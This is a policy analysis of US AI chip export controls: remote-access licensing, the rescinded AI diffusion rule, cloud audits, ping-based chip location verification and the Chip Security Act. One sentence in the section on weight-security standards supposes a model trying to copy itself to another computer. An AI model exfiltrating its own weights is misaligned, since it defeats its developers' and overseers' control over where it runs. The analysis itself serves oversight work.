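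#### The five new countries

The separate licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil applies even if a data centre there has no Chinese customers. The Secretary of Commerce can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. Governments that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the export control system.

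The exemption for American-owned companies applies only if the shipments are reported. Stan describes the reports as monthly, and Morrison Foerster specifies that the exporter, re-exporter or transferor files them. BIS should learn from these reports about chips reaching American-owned sites in Malaysia, so a safety regulator would have some information about those sites, but probably not much about what runs on the chips. An American cloud company in Malaysia still needs a licence if it provides significant compute to a Chinese customer, because the exemption covers only the licence requirement based on destination.

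The rule also requires chip factories and packaging firms to presume that certain advanced chips fall under the controls. BIS now allows fewer ways to overcome that presumption when the designer comes from a country subject to licence requirements. This makes it harder for a Chinese designer to have AI chips made abroad and rent them out from there.

#### The gap inside the United States

When a data centre in Texas rents chips to a Beijing company, there is no export, re-export or foreign transfer. The rule therefore seems not to cover the rental, even though it refers to data centres "wherever located". The 2024 proposal would have required a record of the company's identity. The Remote Access Security Act could cover such rentals because it would regulate the access itself.

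Nobody in Washington has presented the rule as a safety measure for all developers. In *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2026), committee chairman John Moolenaar said America's best AI chips were "not for sale to our foremost enemy" and welcomed the protection of the country's lead. BIS lists harms that safety researchers also worry about, including help with weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks, but gives them as reasons to restrict companies from particular countries.

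Nvidia began screening its own customers before the rule appeared. It reportedly told foreign cloud providers to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China (Udinmwen, 2026, *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*). After the rule appeared, it warned customers that serving Chinese clients could expose them to lawsuits (Morales, 2026, *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule*). Revenue share is a crude measure, because a large provider could earn 49% of its revenue from China and still rent Chinese firms many times the 760 chips that now require a licence. But Nvidia could impose this condition without waiting for a rule, because it decides which customers to supply.

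### Auditing the checks

All of these tools depend on companies checking their own customers, and a cloud provider loses money whenever it turns one away. Avellar and Grunewald propose two audits to address this. Their paper predates the November rule and mainly covers chip exporters, but they expected some of their checks to become relevant to cloud providers if BIS began regulating cloud access.

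Avellar and Grunewald start with a stronger customer check, in which the exporter would use specialised software to search corporate filings and other public records for hidden links to restricted companies. They consider this a good screen before a sale but useless for monitoring afterwards. A cloud provider is better placed to monitor, since its customer keeps coming back and it can repeat the search whenever the customer's ownership changes.

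In a KYC compliance audit, an independent auditor accredited by BIS would review whether the provider had followed BIS guidance when checking its customers. Avellar and Grunewald rate this as moderately effective and not invasive. An audit would catch a provider that skipped the checks or ignored warning signs. It would be much weaker against a customer with convincing false papers, because the provider can follow every step and still accept a customer it should have refused.

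The first users of such an audit might be in China. The H200 conditions in the Federal Register (2026) require "rigorous" screening of remote users, which makes Chinese companies responsible for checking their own cloud customers. To find out whether they do, BIS would need an auditor that both the US and Chinese governments accept.

In a compute provisioning audit, a cloud company reports the FLOP available to each customer twice a year. The audit measures how much computing power customers have rather than establishing who they are. A customer with 2,000 H100s for half a year would have an allocation of about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. That is an estimate of what the customer could have done, since some chips sit idle and others may have been answering chatbot queries. Avellar and Grunewald call the method novel and relatively invasive, because it exposes billing records that companies treat as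 confidential.

The timing of the reports is a bigger weakness for safety. With 2,000 chips, a customer needs about 145 days to reach 10^25 FLOP, so it could start and finish a training run between two reports. An export enforcer can still punish the provider afterwards, but a safety regulator would be too late to prevent a dangerous model from being trained. Monthly reports would help a good deal, and a provider that bills by the hour already has the figures for them.

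### Three customers

Suppose three organisations use H100s. The Malaysian subsidiary of a Beijing company rents 2,000 from a Malaysian cloud provider. An American laboratory trains on 100,000 in Texas, enough to reach 10^26 FLOP in about a month. A French start-up with no Chinese owners rents 3,000 in Virginia from an American cloud company.

| Instrument and status in early December 2026 | Chinese-owned firm in Malaysia | US laboratory in Texas | French start-up on a US cloud |
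|---|---|---|---|
| Egan and Heim's scheme (proposal) | Identity and amount of compute, if Malaysia adopts the scheme | Identity and amount of compute, if it rents its chips | Identity and amount of compute, if above the threshold |
| 2024 cloud rule (apparently never finalised) | Nothing, because the provider is not American | Only that the customer is American | Identity and owners, but no training report |
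| Remote Access Security Act (before the Senate) | Whatever BIS later required | Nothing | Whatever BIS later required |
| November 2026 rule (in force) | Ownership, and a licence application | Nothing | Nothing |
| KYC compliance audit (proposal) | Whether the provider checked properly | Nothing | Nothing |
| Compute provisioning audit (proposal) | Approximate FLOP available | Nothing | Nothing |

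The November rule was written for cases like the Malaysian one. Two thousand H100s total about 32 million TPP, well over the limit, and the provider needs a licence for chips going to Malaysia in any case. If the subsidiary cut its order to 750 chips, the licence requirement for Chinese use would no longer apply. BIS would still review new shipments to the Malaysian provider, but it might learn little about who rented the chips.

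The laboratory in Texas is doing fifty times as much computing but appears almost nowhere in the table. Even Egan and Heim's scheme would not cover it if it owned its data centre. The US government would then have to learn about it through separate reporting requirements for American developers.

If the American cloud company moved the start-up's work from Virginia to Dublin, it would be using exported chips and would have to check that the start-up had no Chinese parent. If there was none, BIS would have no reason to ask anything further. The 2024 rule would have required the company to collect the start-up's details in either place. It would not have required a training report at this scale, because 3,000 chips would take more than two and a half years to reach 10^26 FLOP.

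### What a safety regulator would learn

Customer checks are best at establishing who is renting compute. The November rule gives cloud providers in many countries a strong reason to hire people who can trace ownership, and those people could do the same for a safety regulator. At present, providers only have to rule out links to particular countries. They can clear a customer as not Chinese without recording much about who the customer is or whether it has the skills to train a dangerous model. Extending the duty to every large customer would cost little once providers have the staff and software, but covering customers inside the United States would require a new law.

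A cloud provider knows where its own chips are, so these checks also reveal the location of rented compute, as long as the provider is honest. Nvidia's tracking software might help confirm that location. The checks don't cover clusters that their owners use privately, which include most smugglers' clusters.

A regulator would learn how many chips a customer used and perhaps get an estimate of the FLOP. The training reports in the 2024 proposal would have provided more detail, but that part of the proposal has lost its legal basis. Because of the recommender exemption, some providers must now ask what a tenant is running, but a provider that can see only that the chips are on and the bill is paid has little way to check the answer.

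Rented compute differs most from purchased chips in the power to stop a project. A provider can shut a customer out in minutes, but no export agency can do that to a server in a warehouse in Shenzhen. BIS can refuse a licence for the Malaysian customer before training begins, or require a right to suspend access as a condition of approval. If the Malaysian provider ignored BIS, the agency could withhold the next shipment of chips, though that threat would be weaker if the provider could buy Chinese ones. None of these instruments lets BIS issue an equivalent order for the American laboratory, even if it knew exactly which building to contact.

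## The AI diffusion rule of January 2025 and its rescission

The AI diffusion rule, the broadest chip control the United States has adopted, remained in the regulations for 22 months, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) never enforced it. The outgoing Biden administration issued the rule, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a week before Donald Trump returned to office. Earlier controls covered certain destinations and companies whose parent companies were based there. The diffusion rule required a licence to send advanced AI chips anywhere in the world, with exceptions for shipments that BIS considered low-risk. It also controlled the weights of the most advanced AI models, which are the numbers a model learns in training and are needed to run a copy of it. The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but companies had until 15 May to comply.

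### Three groups of countries

BIS sorted countries into three groups, which Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls* calls tiers. The most favoured group was the United States and 18 partners, including Britain, Japan, Taiwan and ten of the EU's 27 members. Companies based there could generally buy chips without a licence if they certified that they would not pass the chips to outsiders, or rent them to outsiders for training the most advanced models. The most restricted group was Macau and the arms-embargoed countries, including China, where the existing restrictions stayed in place.

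Every other country, including India, Brazil, Poland and Switzerland, faced a cap on the chips it could import. The cap applied according to where a company's ultimate parent was based as well as where the company operated, so a Polish firm could not avoid it by building in Germany.

The basic cap for each country was 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027 combined, equivalent to about 50,000 H100s at about 15,800 TPP each. TPP is the measure of chip performance that BIS now also uses for rented compute. BIS would presume approval for licence applications up to the cap and refuse them beyond it, but it could double the cap for a country whose government gave suitable security assurances.

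A single cluster of 50,000 H100s could complete 10^26 operations in about 58 days at the training rate used earlier, so the cap alone would not have prevented very large training runs in a country. It would have worked mainly by making many buyers share a limited supply.

A company outside the embargoed countries could import chips totalling up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence if it bought directly from the exporter and not through a distributor. BIS applied the limit to the ultimate parent company, so a buyer could not multiply its allowance by setting up subsidiaries.

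Companies that wanted more could apply to become validated end users, which BIS approves in advance in return for security and reporting commitments. BIS had opened this status to data centres in October 2024, and the diffusion rule created two versions. Only companies from the United States or a partner country could become universal validated end users. One approval let such a company build data centres anywhere outside the embargoed countries, but it could place no more than 25% of its AI computing power in capped countries and no more than 7% in any one of them. An American company also had to keep at least half in the United States. An American company with a million H100s could therefore have placed up to 250,000 in capped countries, including at most 70,000 in a single capped country such as Brazil.

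A national validated end user could come from a capped country and needed separate approval for each country where it operated. Its limit rose every quarter until 2027. BIS set these limits to stay about a year behind the clusters it expected the most advanced models to require.

| Provision | Limit (million TPP) | Approximate H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per company per year | 26.9 | 1,700 |
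| Basic country cap, 2025–2027 | 790 | 50,000 |
| National validated end user, first quarter of 2025 | 633 | 40,000 |
| National validated end user, last quarter of 2026 | 4,272.75 | 270,000 |
| National validated end user, 2027 | 5,064 | 320,000 |

These companies' chips did not count towards the country cap. By 2027 a single approved company in India could have held more than six times the country's basic allocation, which gave large buyers a strong reason to accept inspection.

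### The control on model weights

The rule required a licence to export the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. BIS would presume denial for buyers from outside the United States and its partner countries. Companies from those countries could store weights in capped countries if the facility met security standards. The control also covered models that foreign companies trained abroad on chips subject to US export rules. Foreign customers could still use a controlled model over the internet, since the weights would stay on the developer's servers.

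BIS exempted published weights, arguing that their benefits currently outweighed their risks. It also exempted closed models that needed less training compute than a model as capable as the best published one. It reasoned that thieves would have no reason to steal a model weaker than one they could download for free.

Lifting the control on closed models once a published model has similar ability is sensible if the aim is to protect an American lead, but it is a poor way to limit dangerous capabilities. If the published model could help design a pathogen, the control would lapse just as the danger was spreading.

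### What safety oversight could have used

BIS wanted the licence requirement to provide "visibility into the locations, end users, and end uses" of advanced chips. Validated end users would have reported twice a year on the chips at each facility, including any they had lost, broken or resold. National validated end users would also have listed their customers and shown how they could verify that chips had not left the country. Licence applicants had to attach purchase orders, and BIS planned to use these to publish running totals for the country caps.

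Together these records would have given BIS a more nearly complete list of the world's large clusters than anything it collects now. They would have covered much less in the partner countries, where BIS would have received a buyer's certification only when the buyer's chips reached 253 million TPP, or about 16,000 H100s. A French laboratory with 15,000 H100s could have completed a 10^25 FLOP training run in less than three weeks without BIS learning of the purchase.

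The security standards were more detailed. Validated data centres had to meet FedRAMP High, the strictest US government standard for unclassified cloud services, and an accredited assessor had to confirm this every year. The centres also needed vetted staff, protection against tampering, and either constant guard patrols or an intrusion detection system with a 15-minute response time. Operators had to limit how quickly data could leave any system that held controlled model weights. If the permitted rate was high enough for the weights to leak within six months, users could reach the model only through a narrow, closely reviewed interface.

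For a model with one terabyte of weights, a transfer spread over six months runs at about 63 kilobytes a second. BIS designed the limit against theft, but it would also slow a model trying to copy itself to another computer. A safety regulator could adopt this part of the rule almost unchanged, because it depends on what the data centre holds, whoever the adversary is.

Access to chips also depended on how buyers behaved. Validated end users needed permission to train a model above the weight-control threshold in a capped country. They had to keep their chips from supporting unlawful surveillance or censorship and allow on-site reviews, and BIS could revoke their status. National approvals also required an arrangement between the two governments. The rule resembled Belfield's earlier proposal to offer chips in return for compliance, except that it did not require governments to regulate their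 own AI developers.

BIS allowed validated end users to rent out chips for running finished models, and wrote that it would prohibit this only if "equivalent restrictions" applied to computing resources in the United States. This clause came close to reciprocity, because it would have reassured foreign customers that Washington would not impose limits on them that it did not also impose at home. The rule offered no similar assurance about training models.

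### American laboratories at home

The rule placed no limit on what an American company could train in the United States. A laboratory with 100,000 H100s in Texas would not have needed a licence, and it would not have had to report its training runs or test its models before release. The rule's standards for protecting model weights would have applied only to weights the laboratory stored abroad.

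BIS did address some domestic computing. It warned American cloud providers to be suspicious if the US subsidiary of a company from a capped or embargoed country wanted to train a model above the threshold. The provider was supposed to ask whether the customer planned to export the weights.

BIS could also have learned about American companies' domestic chips when they applied to build abroad. To check that a universal validated end user kept half its computing power in the United States, BIS had to know the company's total, and the required reports covered its chips everywhere outside the embargoed countries. The biggest American cloud companies would probably have applied, because they wanted to build in places like Brazil and the Gulf, but a laboratory that kept all its chips in the United States would have had no reason to apply.

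### The stated reasons

BIS wanted to keep advanced AI from "malicious actors" and countries of concern. It cited intelligence assessments that AI could help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction, support cyberattacks and enable mass surveillance. It also relied on the Export Control Reform Act's statement that national security requires American technological leadership.

In its reasons for the rule, BIS said little about risks from AI itself and did not discuss the possibility of a model acting against its developer's wishes. It did quote an October 2024 presidential memorandum warning that harm could occur "even without malicious intent" if AI systems lacked sufficient protections. It also expected slower diffusion to allow "the development of safety mitigations" before the strongest models' weights and the largest clusters spread around the world.

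The point about mitigations is the closest the rule came to a safety argument. The United States would get each new generation of models first and have time to make them safe before other countries had them, but BIS did not require anyone to use that time for safety work.

### The rescission

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced it would rescind and replace the rule. According to Crowell & Moring's *US Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* (2025), the department said the rule stifled innovation, was too complex and undermined diplomatic relations. The law firm O'Melveny reported that the diplomatic concerns involved countries in the Middle East, South Asia and Europe.

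BIS issued three guidance documents at the same time. In one, it warned that using certain Huawei Ascend AI chips anywhere in the world probably violated American export controls, because Huawei had likely obtained the underlying technology unlawfully. Another listed warning signs of diversion and the checks that chip sellers should make. The third covered American chips used to train models for Chinese companies, a problem BIS addressed again in its November 2026 rule. BIS asked companies to be more careful about whom they dealt with, but the guidance did not replace the diffusion rule's regular chip reports.

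The rule legally remained in force after the announcement. According to Pillsbury, another law firm, companies had to make "risk-based decisions" about compliance. In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, whether the press release was itself a "rule" under the Congressional Review Act. That law requires agencies to submit new rules to Congress.

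The uncertainty even affected the controls on China. In May 2026 BIS had to confirm that Chinese-owned companies outside China still needed a licence for advanced chips, a requirement dating from 2023. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) attributed the ambiguity to the rollback of the diffusion rule. It probably arose because the diffusion rule had narrowed an older provision on Chinese-owned companies so that it no longer mentioned the most powerful chips, which the new worldwide requirement covered. Once BIS stopped enforcing the worldwide requirement, a reader of the regulations could reasonably wonder whether these companies still needed a licence for those chips.

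BIS sent a final rule to replace the diffusion rule, called "AI Action Plan Implementation", to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 and withdrew it on 13 March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). BIS had earlier described the planned rule as a "more streamlined framework" for deploying American AI abroad.

The Bureau of Industry and Security issued the formal rescission on 19 November 2026, in the same rule that restricted remote access, and described it as formalising the decision of May 2025. Morrison Foerster notes that it removed most of the diffusion rule, including the control on model weights, but kept two parts. One is an exception that lets private companies make and store chips without a licence for each shipment. The other extends the foreign direct product rule to advanced chips going anywhere in the world.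 A future administration that wanted worldwide licensing would therefore already have jurisdiction over most foreign-made chips containing American technology, and would only need to restore the licence requirement.

### Was the rule a good idea?

The best argument for the rule was that smugglers go wherever the controls are weakest. BIS cited reports that Chinese companies had bought chips through subsidiaries in countries where no licence was required. A worldwide requirement leaves no such country to move to. The 2026 rule covers five high-risk countries, so a smuggling network in Malaysia can move to a country outside the five. Anthropic publicly supported the diffusion rule and wanted a lower limit on small orders.

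Nvidia called the diffusion rule overreach, and foreign governments had reason to agree. Seventeen EU members faced caps, including Poland and Portugal, both NATO allies. Companies had to work out which of several exceptions applied to them, track a buyer's purchases from all its suppliers, and plan around limits that BIS had set as far as three years ahead. Capped countries might also have turned to Chinese suppliers.

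Most of these objections were to the caps, but the administration dropped the reporting as well. BIS could have kept the reporting, for example by approving nearly every sale in exchange for a record of where the chips went. That would have done less than the caps to preserve the American lead, but it would have kept most of what a safety regulator could use.

Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access to Frontier AI* (2025) predicted that the concerns behind the rule would continue to motivate Trump officials. That was true of Chinese access to chips abroad, which BIS restricted again in 2026, but officials lost interest in a worldwide count of chips.

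### Selling the controls

While the diffusion rule's status was unresolved, the administration began negotiating over the older controls on China. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the July 2025 reversal of restrictions on Nvidia's H20 chip to a trade deal over Chinese rare-earth magnets. In August, President Trump confirmed that Nvidia and AMD would give the US government 15% of their revenue from licensed sales to China.

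In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 chip to approved customers in China if the government received 25%, a larger share than before. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the Export Control Reform Act bars fees for licence applications, so the government needed another way to collect the money. In January 2026 Trump imposed a 25% tariff on certain advanced chips. H200s are made in Taiwan and have to pass through an American testing laboratory on their way to China, so the government can collect its share as an import duty.

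Under the January licensing policy, the Bureau of Industry and Security requires applicants to list remote users located in, or owned by companies from, eight countries: Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela. This condition would interest a safety regulator because the lists could show who is renting the H200s inside China, which American officials would otherwise struggle to find out.

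A government willing to trade chips for magnets or money could also trade them for information, such as reports on large training runs or the results of safety tests. Chinese buyers might agree if they wanted the chips enough, but there is no sign that American negotiators have asked. The leverage also depends on Chinese demand, and Beijing has discouraged its companies from buying.

Using these controls to enforce a safety agreement would be much harder. A country has to be able to count on getting chips while it complies and losing them when it doesn't. If Washington will restore access in return for a concession on minerals, a country that breaks the safety terms can expect to regain access by conceding something else. If Washington will also cut off access during a tariff dispute, a country can lose its supply even while it complies. Either way, the country has less reason to comply.

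Revenue sharing gives the government a financial interest in approving sales. A 25% share of $10 billion in H200 sales would be $2.5 billion. An official who wanted to stop a sale on safety grounds would have to overcome the seller's objections and also persuade colleagues to give up that money.

The diffusion rule shows that the problem predates revenue sharing. BIS issued it as an interim final rule without first asking for public comment, which export control law allows. That let the Biden administration act in its last week, and the next administration stopped enforcement with a press release. A safety regime based on the same powers could end as quickly. Putting the reporting duties in a statute would help because repealing them would require a vote in Congress, although an administration could still fail to enforce them.

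The 2023 requirement for Chinese-owned companies abroad survived the change of president. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains that it also survived the decision not to enforce the diffusion rule. The requirement has support in both parties because it is aimed at China. The worldwide reporting that safety oversight needs did not have comparable support, and the companies that would have had to file the reports were among the rule's opponents.

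An interruption also does lasting damage to a registry. Under the diffusion rule's timetable, BIS would have received three rounds of half-yearly chip reports by November 2026. A government that starts a registry now has to find the chips sold during the gap, some of which have already changed hands.

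## Verifying where chips are, and the bills that would require it

A sales registry goes out of date as soon as a buyer moves or resells a chip. To learn where the chip is now, an official can visit the data centre, ask the owner for proof, or get evidence from the chip itself. All three are forms of location verification, a term for any method of checking that an exported chip is where it should be.

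Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, said in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that BIS has no reliable way to know where chips end up after the first export. The article also describes a deal, reported by Bloomberg, that sent more than 8,000 AI chips worth $300 million to Russia over six months through an Indian pharmaceutical company. A drug company is not an obviously suspicious customer, so a check on the buyer might not have stopped the sale. A later check on the chips' location could have shown that they had left India.

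### Timing a chip's reply

Researchers have paid most attention to ping-based location verification, also known as delay-based verification. It limits how far away a chip can be by timing a message to the chip and back:

1. A trusted server in a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a challenge. This is a random number, so nobody can prepare the reply in advance.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and returns the result.
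3. The server checks the signature to confirm that this particular chip replied, and not some other computer closer to the server.
4. The server converts the time between challenge and reply into the greatest distance the message could have travelled.

The signature is an example of attestation, in which a chip cryptographically proves its identity or what software it is running.

The conversion in the last step depends on the speed of light in optical fibre, which is about 200 km per millisecond. The signal has to travel out and back, so each millisecond of delay allows for at most 100 km of distance:

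greatest distance (km) = 100 × round-trip time (ms)

If a company in Singapore has bought an H100, and a landmark server in Singapore receives the chip's signed reply after 2 milliseconds, the chip must be within 200 km. It cannot be in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 km away, because a signal would need about 26 milliseconds for the round trip even through a perfectly straight cable. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is nearly 2,000 km from Singapore, so any reply within about 19 milliseconds rules out the whole of mainland China.

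A slow reply alone can't show whether a chip has been moved. If the reply takes 40 milliseconds, the chip could be anywhere within 4,000 km of the server, an area that includes both Singapore and Shenzhen. It may be in China, or it may be a few streets from the server on a congested network. The time the chip takes to compute its signature also counts as travel time, so 3 milliseconds of signing adds 300 km to the limit. The server can repeat the test and keep the fastest reply, since one fast reply is enough to rule out distant places. If a chip gives no fast reply over several weeks, officials have a reason to investigate but no proof that anyone has moved it.

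The landmark also has to be close to the chip, especially near a border. Hanoi is only about 130 km from China, so a landmark server there would need a reply from the chip within about 1.3 milliseconds to rule out China. Several landmarks help because each limits how far away the chip can be, and the chip has to be within all of those limits. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, warns in *Location Verification for AI Chips* that planning such a network is not trivial and that the plan would need revising as internet routes change.

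### Why not use GPS?

Satellite positioning is accurate to between 3 and 100 metres in most cases, compared with 10 to 1,000 km for timing methods, according to IAPS. But satellite signals are too weak to pass through the walls of data centres, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, and IAPS notes that faking them can cost as little as $200. Methods that locate a device from nearby mobile-phone masts or wifi routers are also fairly precise but, like satellite positioning, rely on insecure public systems.

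Timing methods are harder to fake because a signal cannot travel faster than light. IAPS thinks moderately and highly capable attackers could still manipulate them, but expects that combining them with a central chip registry would make large-scale deception impractical for most groups without government backing. That would help against commercial smugglers, but it is less reassuring for a safety agreement, where the party with a reason to cheat might be a state.

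How precisely a regulator needs to locate a chip depends on the question. IAPS separates the "anti-smuggling" problem of showing that a chip is outside certain countries from the general problem of locating it. It considers methods for the first ready to use as soon as possible, while the second still has unresolved technical issues. In the Singapore example, a 2-millisecond reply is enough to show that the chip is outside the restricted countries, but not which country it is in, because parts of Malaysia and Indonesia are also within 200 km.

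Even at its most accurate, the method cannot always show which country a chip is in. CSET, the Georgetown research centre, puts the method's accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), and Johor Bahru in Malaysia is less than 15 miles from central Singapore. An export enforcer mainly needs to know that the chip is not in China, but a safety regulator would need to know which government can send someone to the building.

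### CSET's comparison of five methods

In October 2026 CSET's Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen published *Tracking AI Chips*, which compares ways to verify where chips are. Feldgoise said in Tavenner's interview that they judged five categories of methods on whether they were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and ping-based verification met all four criteria. The other methods fell short on security, and some also on accuracy or verifiability.

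Avellar and Grunewald had rated several of the same methods for effectiveness a few weeks earlier. The two assessments mostly agree:

| Method | CSET: meets all four criteria? | Avellar and Grunewald: effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | Yes | High |
| Ping-based verification | Yes | High |
| Returning selected chips by mail | No | High |
| Video inspection | No | Medium |
| Inventory management software | No | Not rated |
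| GPS and network-based location | No | Not rated |

CSET disagrees with Avellar and Grunewald about asking owners to send chips back. In Avellar and Grunewald's version, an inspector picks chips at random and gives the owner short notice to return them. An owner who has sold the chips to a smuggler would struggle to produce them in time. CSET's standard is stricter because a method must meet all four criteria to pass, and one that catches many careless smugglers can still be too insecure to rely on alone. Avellar and Grunewald share some of CSET's doubts about video, warning that an operator could stage the scene or generate the footage with AI.

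CSET also compared the cost of the two methods that passed. The researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios, modelling each method's cost and the number of diverted chips it would be expected to detect. In every scenario, pings detected at least as many chips per dollar as physical inspections. Because estimates of smuggling vary widely, it helps that the result depends less on any single guess. But the scenarios all come from the same modelling approach, and nobody has data on how smugglers would react to regular pings. Feldgoise said that the added costs could deter some smuggling, but that exactly how much is "unknowable".

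The comparison also counts only diverted chips. An inspector inside a data centre can find unlisted chips and see how the operator has connected the hardware and how much power the building draws. A safety regulator would want this information, which pings don't provide. Inspections may therefore be better value for safety oversight than for export enforcement.

IAPS estimated that a software-only ping system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years, which is under 1% of BIS's annual enforcement budget. Investigating suspicious results would cost extra and would probably soon become the larger expense.

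### What inspectors can add

An inspector first has to know which chips should be in the building. According to Avellar and Grunewald, BIS has licence applications and export filings, but these record total shipments over time, not what is on site today. The general record-keeping rules do not require companies to keep inventory logs, but validated end users already have to keep them, so BIS could extend that duty to other sites. The inspector would then compare the serial numbers on a random sample of chips with the site's log.

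Such a visit can fail if inspectors are shown non-working replica servers like those prosecutors describe in the Super Micro case. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors verify in advance who will meet them, test whether the equipment works and check the labels for tampering. Pings would also have helped, since a non-working server cannot sign a challenge.

Avellar and Grunewald suggest using the methods together, with continuous pings, periodic video checks, and inspections of high-risk sites or places where the pings look wrong. A chip in a crate or a warehouse is switched off and cannot reply to pings, so smugglers may have it for months before someone installs it. A registry helps because it lets officials notice that a chip sold in March has still not replied by June.

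### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence already does part of this job. The company introduced it in 2025 so customers could monitor their own chips. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) describes it as a free managed service, also available as an open-source project, that displays a customer's chips around the world, monitors their condition and uses cryptography to check their integrity.

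On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States to use the tool. Neoclouds are newer cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. Nvidia said customers could use the tool to verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits, and that it covered more than 100,000 data-centre chips. The company also promised to keep checking customers' sites after delivery. It had earlier taken a smaller step by requiring cloud providers in Southeast Asia to join a monitoring programme to qualify as official partners, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*.

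Stanciuc (2026) noted in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* that Bloomberg described the announcement as a shift from Nvidia's past opposition to tighter controls. The announcement came three days before Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to testify to the Senate Banking Committee about chips reaching China.

The tool's coverage is still small. Epoch AI's central estimate of chips smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025 is more than four times the number Fleet Intelligence covers. Voltgrid News points out that Nvidia has not said when the requirement begins, which chip models it applies to or what will happen to companies that refuse. The tool relies on attestation that works only on Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, which excludes the older H100 and H200. Those older chips are still used for a lot of training and will remain useful to smugglers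 for some time.

Nvidia did not explain in its announcement how the software establishes a chip's location, so it is also unclear how well the tool would resist tampering by its own users. The result could be strong evidence if an independent server times the replies, but if a customer's own computers supply the information, the tool would resemble the inventory software that failed CSET's security test. The difference matters more to BIS, which needs evidence about companies that may be lying, than to an honest company that wants to find a missing server.

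Still, a private requirement can take effect quickly, and some of Nvidia's partners seem willing to accept it. Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an American company with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that the company would adopt Fleet Intelligence if that helped its customers get approval for chips. But Nvidia can change or drop the requirement, and a safety regulator would have no say unless the requirement were written into law.

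### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would put a similar duty into law. Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced it in May 2025, and Congress has since changed it considerably.

The 2025 version covered chips and computers under classifications 3A090 and 4A090, the same categories as the main export controls. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, each product would have needed a "chip security mechanism" before export, such as an export certificate, regular check-ins with a server or software that confirms the chip's identity. Exporters would also have had to report credible evidence of diversion, tampering or unauthorised use.

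The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a more flexible version in March 2026. Its definition of a chip security mechanism, quoted by Rehman, includes software, firmware, hardware and physical measures. The Commerce Department could choose to require only periodic on-site audits. The bill also gives the department one year to impose the requirement, which is longer than the 2025 version allowed.

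Two phrases in the March version limit what Commerce could demand. The mechanism has to allow reliable checks for diversion only "to the maximum extent practicable", and with techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day the bill becomes law. This wording addresses much of the industry's complaint about feasibility, but it also means the duty would not automatically become stricter as better methods appeared.

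The March version applies to chips that a company exports, re-exports or transfers "to or within a foreign country". It does not cover a chip that goes straight to a data centre in Texas. It also seems not to cover a chip that was already abroad when the requirement began, unless someone moves or sells it again. Most of the hundreds of thousands of chips that smugglers have probably already taken to China would therefore remain unverified.

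In July 2026 lawmakers moved to add the Chip Security Act and two other export-control bills to the annual defence bill, a move Beijing denounced (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*).

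The last known obstacle was Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee. He first signalled support for the chip measures on 3 December, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The next day, Faisal (2026) wrote in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Scott's approval was the last one needed and that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the three bills. Citing Bloomberg, Faisal added that Congress could release the defence package within days.

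| | Introduced, May 2025 | House committee, March 2026 | Defence bill, as reported on 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips covered | Those under 3A090 and 4A090, before export | Covered chips exported to or moved within a foreign country | Advanced AI chips shipped abroad |
| Accepted methods | Built-in mechanisms such as server check-ins | Software, firmware, hardware or physical measures, including audits | Location tracking or inventory monitoring |
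| Deadline for Commerce | Shorter than in the March version | One year after enactment | Not yet reported |

"Inventory monitoring" in Faisal's summary could mean either on-site inventories or inventory software. The March version accepts on-site inventories, in which a person goes to the data centre and counts the chips. CSET thinks physical inspections of this kind are good enough. If the final bill also accepts inventory software, a company could comply with a method that CSET considers insecure. CSET recommended that BIS at first accept any method that meets all four criteria.

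What happens to the 2025 reporting duty also matters. If exporters must report chips that appear in the wrong place or stop responding to location checks, BIS will build up a record of how and where diversion happens. Much of that information may stay with the companies if they only have to install a mechanism.

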